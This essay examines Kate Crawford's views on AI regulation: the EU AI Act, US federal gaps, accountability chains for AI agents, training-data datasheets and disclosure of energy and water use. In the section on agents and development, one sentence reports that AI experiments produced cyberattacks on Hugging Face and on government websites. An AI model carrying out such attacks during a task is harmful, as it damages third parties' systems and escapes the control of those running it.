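By 2023, Crawford approved of part of the draft Act. She told Baker that it contained "more attempts" to build testing and auditing into a technology's lifecycle, and contrasted this with Silicon Valley's habit of releasing a product first and seeing what happened.

The Act requires testing before sale, but in most cases the company does the testing itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Act follows the EU's approach to products such as toys and lifts, which assumes that the manufacturer knows its product best and so should assess it. With medicines, a public authority examines the evidence before approving a sale. Crawford has repeatedly asked for AI rules like those for medicines, but the law she praised uses a different and weaker model. The final Act kept self-assessment for most high-risk systems, including hiring software.

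It also added a requirement closer to her algorithmic impact assessments. Public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score loan applicants, will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Unlike Crawford's version, this assessment doesn't require them to consult the people affected, though the preamble suggests it.

In April 2023, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) urged the EU to regulate general-purpose models from data collection onwards and to hold their developers accountable for the data they use. The AI Now Institute helped lead the work and signed as an institution. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute with Crawford, also signed, but Crawford is not among the authors or signatories. The brief is close to her views, but it isn't evidence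 of what she thought of the EU's negotiations.

Crawford told Baker that the United States had a "regulation debt", meaning that it lacked both an AI law and the strong federal privacy law on which one could build. This gap matters for facial recognition, for example. The EU's draft left private uses out of its ban, but the GDPR still covered them. No comparable federal law applies to an American shop that scans its customers' faces, although some states restrict the practice.

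American law can do slightly more than the word "debt" suggests. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the commission acted years after the harm began, and it acted against only one company.

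Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. A bipartisan bill cleared a House committee in 2022 but went no further, and another attempt failed in 2024. States have filled part of the gap with their own privacy and AI laws, and the federal dispute is now over whether they should be allowed to. In July 2025 the Senate left a moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget package, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*. That December, Trump signed an executive order meant to limit such laws, which Hendrix (2025) discusses in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*. If Crawford was right about the debt in 2023, the federal government has since put more effort into stopping states from addressing it than into addressing it itself.

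### Responsibility for AI agents

Crawford discussed the regulation of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026. In *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, Ahmed (2026) quotes her as describing a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each say that it isn't yet clear who is responsible. She called this unacceptable and expected regulators to move towards "a very strong chain of accountability", but did not propose a particular rule.

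The EU AI Act already has a chain of this kind and sets out each party's duties. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it to an employer, the model's maker has the duties for general-purpose models, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer.

Responsibility is harder to trace when the vendor didn't sell the agent for recruitment. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to clear a backlog of 300 applications, and it rejects 280 of them. Under the Act, a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The employer may not know this has happened, and may have little ability to test a system it didn't build. The original provider would normally have to help with documentation, but it can avoid this by stating clearly that customers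 must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Gebru and colleagues warned in 2023 against letting developers escape responsibility through a disclaimer, and the final law allows this in a limited form.

The Act also contains little on who must pay when an AI system causes harm. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software that injures people, damages property or destroys data. A rejected job applicant has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. Crawford's point about the shell game therefore applies more strongly to compensation than to compliance.

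Two other kinds of case, war and AI development, fall largely outside the Act. Crawford raised the first herself when she asked what the red lines should be for agents on the battlefield. The think tank CFG notes in its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) that the Act leaves military and national security AI largely unregulated. On development, MacCarthy and Beier's *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) describes AI experiments that summer which led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, before any outsider had access to the models. With no deployer or customer to blame, it was clear who was responsible, but the Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

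In Barcelona, Crawford also appealed to industry. She said that the standards for agents were not yet set and that people "in rooms like this" would discuss what they should look like. This is surprising because she had spent years arguing that companies shouldn't write their own rules, and the audience at a trade fair consists largely of companies that sell the technology.

The appeal is compatible with her case for law if standards fill in the details of legal duties. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and leaves it to technical standards to specify how companies can show this. Engineers from industry do much of that work because they have the knowledge. But this gives companies considerable influence over what the law means in practice, and Gebru and colleagues noted that critics had already attacked the arrangement. If the standards for agents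 came first and no law followed, they would be voluntary commitments of the kind Crawford rejects. She mentioned regulators in Barcelona, so she probably did not intend that, but she does not say in her published remarks what the law should require of the people in the room.

### Her recent silence on the final laws

Crawford appears to have published no assessment of the final EU AI Act, the 2026 omnibus or Trump's orders on AI. She may have discussed the new European law in talks. State Library Victoria (2024), for example, announced a lecture she was giving in Australia by asking whether societies have robust guardrails for AI. Her views on the 2021 draft should not be treated as an assessment of the law now in force.

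Crawford lectured in Berlin on 20 August 2026, less than a month after the omnibus appeared in the Official Journal, but the abstract of her lecture, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Mapping Empires* (2026), doesn't mention the Act. It compares today's AI with five centuries of colonial and military power, and argues that governments now treat the most advanced models as strategic assets and instruments of statecraft, not merely as products. This complicates her earlier position, since a government that sees a company's models as a strategic asset has a reason to regulate the company lightly.

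## Disclosure of training data and environmental costs

Crawford complains that the EU AI Act gives too little attention to what goes into AI. A more modest demand is that companies at least disclose what data they trained a model on and how much energy and water it uses. She helped design a possible format for disclosing training data.

### What a datasheet records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one that comes with a capacitor and lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing comparable at the time, although developers were using them off the shelf to build systems for hiring and criminal justice. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru led the project, and Crawford was one of the paper's seven authors.

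In a datasheet, the people who create a dataset answer several dozen questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. Suppose a company gathers a million photographs of faces. The datasheet would record where the photographs came from, whether the people in them knew and consented, and whether they can withdraw consent. It would also record how much the company paid any workers who collected the photographs, and estimate the energy used in the collection. A full datasheet therefore covers some of the labour and environmental costs that Crawford writes about.

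The authors tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the authors spread them through the form. After advice from lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

The people who make a dataset also fill in its datasheet, so the datasheet doesn't prove what the dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that filling one in takes time and may expose a company to legal risk. That risk is probably a large part of why companies that train on scraped text have been reluctant to disclose much, since an honest answer about consent could be used in a copyright lawsuit. Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to test datasheets internally by 2020, but three years later Crawford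 told Baker that datasheets were still not an industry standard.

### The secrecy around GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the training data, citing competition and safety. Crawford objected that nobody outside the company could properly investigate the model before people started relying on it. She had spent much of the previous five years examining training datasets in detail, and told Baker that she kept "finding horrors in there". She also pointed out that the artists and writers whose work went into such models were receiving nothing for it.

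Her objection is stronger for some purposes than others. A tester can measure how often a model misjudges job applications without seeing its training data. But it is very hard to tell from a model's answers whether the company used a particular novelist's books, or whether the model did well in an exam because the questions were in its training data. OpenAI's reasons also justify withholding its technical methods better than they justify withholding a list of sources.

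### Datasheets in the EU AI Act

Crawford told Baker that datasheets were "being built into things like the AI Act". The draft did include them, and the European Union (2024) kept the provision in the final law. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, calls for "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". They must cover where the data came from, its scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The annex doesn't cite the 2018 paper, but its use of the word "datasheets" makes some influence likely.

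These datasheets differ from the ones she helped design. Providers have to supply them only "where relevant", and the annex doesn't ask about workers' pay. The documentation goes to the authorities and any outside body that assesses the system, not to the public. This is also one of the postponed high-risk duties, and the European Union's omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form.

Annex IV also would not have required disclosures about GPT-4, because a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system. A separate annex requires makers of such models to record the type and source of their training data, but they only have to show this record to the authorities if asked.

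### The public summary of training data

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using a six-page form from the Commission. The form covers the provider and the kinds of data, then each source in turn: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It ends with questions about how the provider respected copyright restrictions and removed illegal content.

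For scraped data, the provider must name the websites from which it took the most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission set the threshold for large companies at the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A woman who runs a small recipe blog and wants to know whether a company trained its model on her work probably won't find out from the summary, because most small sites will fall outside the top 10%. If her site is listed, she can show the listing to a lawyer, but she still won't know which pages the company copied.

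The Commission was trying to balance Crawford's interest in disclosure against trade secrets, and a list of major sources is far more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from major providers, although many of those providers had released updated models.

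This is partly a matter of timing, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. But the episode still supports Crawford's view of corporate goodwill. For at least five months, companies had a legal duty to disclose but could not be punished for ignoring it, and the largest ones published nothing. The AI Office can now fine them, so what they publish from now on will be a better test.

### The 2024 article in Nature

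In February 2024 Crawford published a short article in Nature, *Generative AI's environmental costs are soaring*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that AI would need an energy breakthrough such as nuclear fusion. Crawford wanted "pragmatic actions", such as more efficient models and better-designed data centres, instead of "pipe-dream technologies".

She cited an estimate that ChatGPT was already using as much energy as 33,000 homes. Her other main figures were about water, and also appear in The Decoder's *Generative AI's environmental costs are "closely guarded corporate secrets," scientist criticizes*. A data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa, that served GPT-4 accounted for about 6% of local water use in July 2022. Google's water use had risen by 20% in a year and Microsoft's by 34%. By 2027, AI worldwide might need half as much water as the United Kingdom.

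The company figures cover all kinds of computing, so they can't show how much of the increase was due to AI. The comparison with the United Kingdom comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023). *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. Withdrawal means taking water from a river or aquifer, even if most of it flows back. Nearly all of this water would pass through power stations, and only about a tenth of the total, 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, would evaporate. The British figure also counts withdrawals, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't mean that AI would use up half of Britain's water.

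Crawford welcomed the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024*, a bill that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had introduced that month. The bill would require the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's environmental effects, from the extraction of raw materials to electronic waste, within two years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would bring together researchers, companies and civil society to work out how to measure these effects, and then set up a voluntary reporting system for companies.

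Crawford objected mainly to that last provision. She argued that voluntary measures rarely lead to consistent reporting because they depend on goodwill, a criticism she also makes of ethics codes. She called on legislators to require environmental reporting and set benchmarks for energy and water use, and she wanted independent bodies to audit companies regularly.

LegiScan, a website that tracks legislation, lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Congress did not pass even this voluntary version, which may be a reason to doubt that a mandatory one could have passed. The bill's failure also ended its plan for the government study, which would have gone ahead whether or not any company cooperated.

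### What the EU requires on energy and water

The EU AI Act already requires some of what Crawford wanted. Makers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they haven't measured it, they can base the estimate on the computing power used. Providers of high-risk systems must record the computing resources used in development, but not the energy consumed.

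*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov et al., 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU had binding rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models. It also found two large gaps in those rules. The figures go to authorities that must keep them confidential, so researchers, campaigners and customers can't see them. The rules also mainly concern training, although a popular model keeps using energy every time someone sends it a query. Final training runs used only 5.7% of OpenAI's reported computing budget in 2024.

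A voluntary code of practice, which most major AI companies have signed, adds a record of the computing power a model needs to answer requests. But a company can leave the code at any time and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, the European Parliament's version would have required high-risk systems to log their energy consumption, and makers of large models to measure and reduce their use of resources from design through to everyday use. Negotiators removed most of this. The final Act requires the Commission to request technical standards on saving energy and other resources, and providers of high-risk systems to report serious harm to the environment. Warso and Shrishak (2024), in *Hope*, list these duties and call them inadequate, partly because so much depends on standards that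 did not yet exist.

The Act doesn't require model makers to disclose water use, and it doesn't include the benchmarks or independent environmental audits that Crawford asked for. Another EU law, however, requires operators of data centres with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use to a European database, which publishes aggregate figures.

Reporting water use by building may be more useful than reporting it by model, because water shortages are local. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the western and southwestern United States have about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's impact on scarce water. People in a dry town need to know how much water the nearby data centre takes, which an aggregate figure doesn't show. Often the operator doesn't know either, since fewer than a third of operators measure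 how efficiently they use water. Mandatory reporting would force the rest to install meters, which is a better argument for Crawford's proposal than corporate secrecy alone.

### Half a litre of water

In her Green European Journal interview, Crawford cited a figure of half a litre of water per ChatGPT query. The figure almost certainly comes from Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, used half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. At some point between the study and the interview, the estimate for 10 to 50 responses became a figure for one.

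The landlord letter is about the size of the request they had in mind, with up to 800 words going in and 150 to 300 coming out. They assumed that the servers need 4 watt-hours of electricity to write it. At Microsoft's American data centres, cooling evaporates an average of 0.55 millilitres of water per watt-hour, which makes 2.2 millilitres. Once the building's own consumption is included, the 4 watt-hours become 4.68, and American power stations evaporate about 3.14 millilitres for each of them:

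4 × 0.55 + 4.68 × 3.14 ≈ 16.9 millilitres

That is a little more than a tablespoon, so half a litre would cover about 30 letters. The amount varies by location, from 7 millilitres in Ireland to 47.5 in Washington State. By the study's numbers, Crawford's figure was between 10 and 70 times too high.

Companies have since published their own figures for water use. In June 2025 Altman gave an average of about 0.32 millilitres per ChatGPT query, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated it. In July the French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a one-page answer, in an analysis covering the model's life cycle. Google reported 0.26 millilitres in August for the median text prompt to Gemini. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, Google counted only the water that cools its data centres.

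| Estimate | Water per response | Responses from half a litre |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Crawford cited, 2023 | 500 ml | 1 |
| Mistral, 2025 | 45 ml | 11 |
| Li and colleagues, US average for GPT-3 | 16.9 ml | 30 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.32 ml | about 1,600 |
| Google, 2025 | 0.26 ml | about 1,900 |

Google's figure excludes the water used to generate its electricity. The company put the median prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, which at the American average for power stations adds 0.75 millilitres, for a total of about 1 millilitre. That is still about 500 times less than the figure Crawford cited. Google's estimate differs from that of Li and colleagues mostly because they used a higher electricity figure, 4 watt-hours rather than 0.24. Li and colleagues thought their estimate was, if anything, too low, but for an ordinary prompt in 2025 it was probably much too high.

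A median is also a poor guide to heavy use. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, use on average 30 times more energy than other models. They cite an outside estimate of 18 watt-hours for a medium-length response from OpenAI's GPT-5. At the rates in the water study, such a response would use roughly 70 millilitres of water, so about seven of them would use half a litre. An AI agent that works on a task for hours could use far more. Crawford's figure was wrong for a chatbot's answer in 2023, but it might not be far off for some tasks people now give AI.

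### What the error means for her case

Secrecy doesn't excuse the mistake, because the correct range was in the study for anyone who checked. Crawford asks companies for reliable numbers, so she should be careful with her own. A claim this far off also makes it easier for the industry to dismiss her other claims.

Crawford's case for disclosure still holds despite this, and the estimates in the table support it fairly well. Even without the half-litre figure, they differ by a factor of more than 150, largely because each company chose what to count. Li and colleagues had to start from an old estimate for GPT-3 and guess where OpenAI ran the model. Google did publish its figure without any law requiring it, and the figure was reassuring, but the company decided to leave out the water used to generate electricity. As Ebert and colleagues point out, neither Google nor Mistral has said how many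 prompts it handles in total.

A small figure per prompt can mislead as much as a large one if the total is missing. ChatGPT was handling an estimated 2.5 billion requests a day in 2025. At Altman's figure of 0.32 millilitres each, they would use 800,000 litres a day worldwide. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a single data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, would have taken about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in a drought-stricken region. The data centre was meant for more than chatbots, but its neighbours had to go to court to get information about the project, and an average per prompt would not have helped them.

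Ebert and colleagues propose rules that would address most of this. Companies would have to publish the energy and water their models use in operation, the yearly totals, the number of queries and the regions where the computing takes place. Independent testers would run models on the same tasks and hardware and rate them from one to five stars, as refrigerators are rated. This resembles Crawford's suggestion in the Green European Journal that AI should have transparency laws like those for cars. Ebert and colleagues answer the objection about trade secrets by arguing that too many factors affect energy use for a rival to work out a company's methods from it. This argument is convincing for energy and water but less so for the number of queries, because competitors could use it to see how fast a product is growing.

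### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

Companies that publish a figure aren't thereby obliged to reduce it. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that transparency can't produce accountability on its own, and that lawmakers who require nothing more give the public a false sense of protection. They count transparency among four popular "half measures", along with reducing bias, ethics principles and individual control over data. They want lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies, ban the most dangerous systems outright and let people sue.

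Critics of disclosure requirements take much of their argument from Crawford's own work, which is awkward for her. They rely on *Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article in which she and the communication scholar Mike Ananny set out ten limits of transparency. The article argues that seeing inside a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it, and that a company can release so much information that the damaging part goes unnoticed. It also argues that disclosure puts the burden on individuals to find the information, understand it and work out what to do about it.

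The EU's rules show several of these limits. The recipe blogger has to find the right summary, search a long list of domains and pay for a lawyer. The authorities can learn how much energy a model took to train, but the Act does not cap it.

Crawford doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly in her writing on environmental disclosure. Judging by her other proposals, she would probably reply that she never meant disclosure to work alone. She told Baker that regulators could demand more transparency, more auditability and "ultimately, greater accountability", which suggests that she sees transparency as a step towards accountability. Independent auditors would check whether a company's numbers are true, and benchmarks would let people compare them. A regulator with the power to punish could then act on the results.

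Car emissions rules are a useful precedent. Carmakers were already publishing emissions figures when American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to cheat in tests. Independent researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road, and the company had broken legal limits. Crawford's proposals for AI include independent measurement but are much vaguer about limits. She didn't say how much energy or water use would be too much, or what should happen to a company that reports honestly and misses the benchmark.
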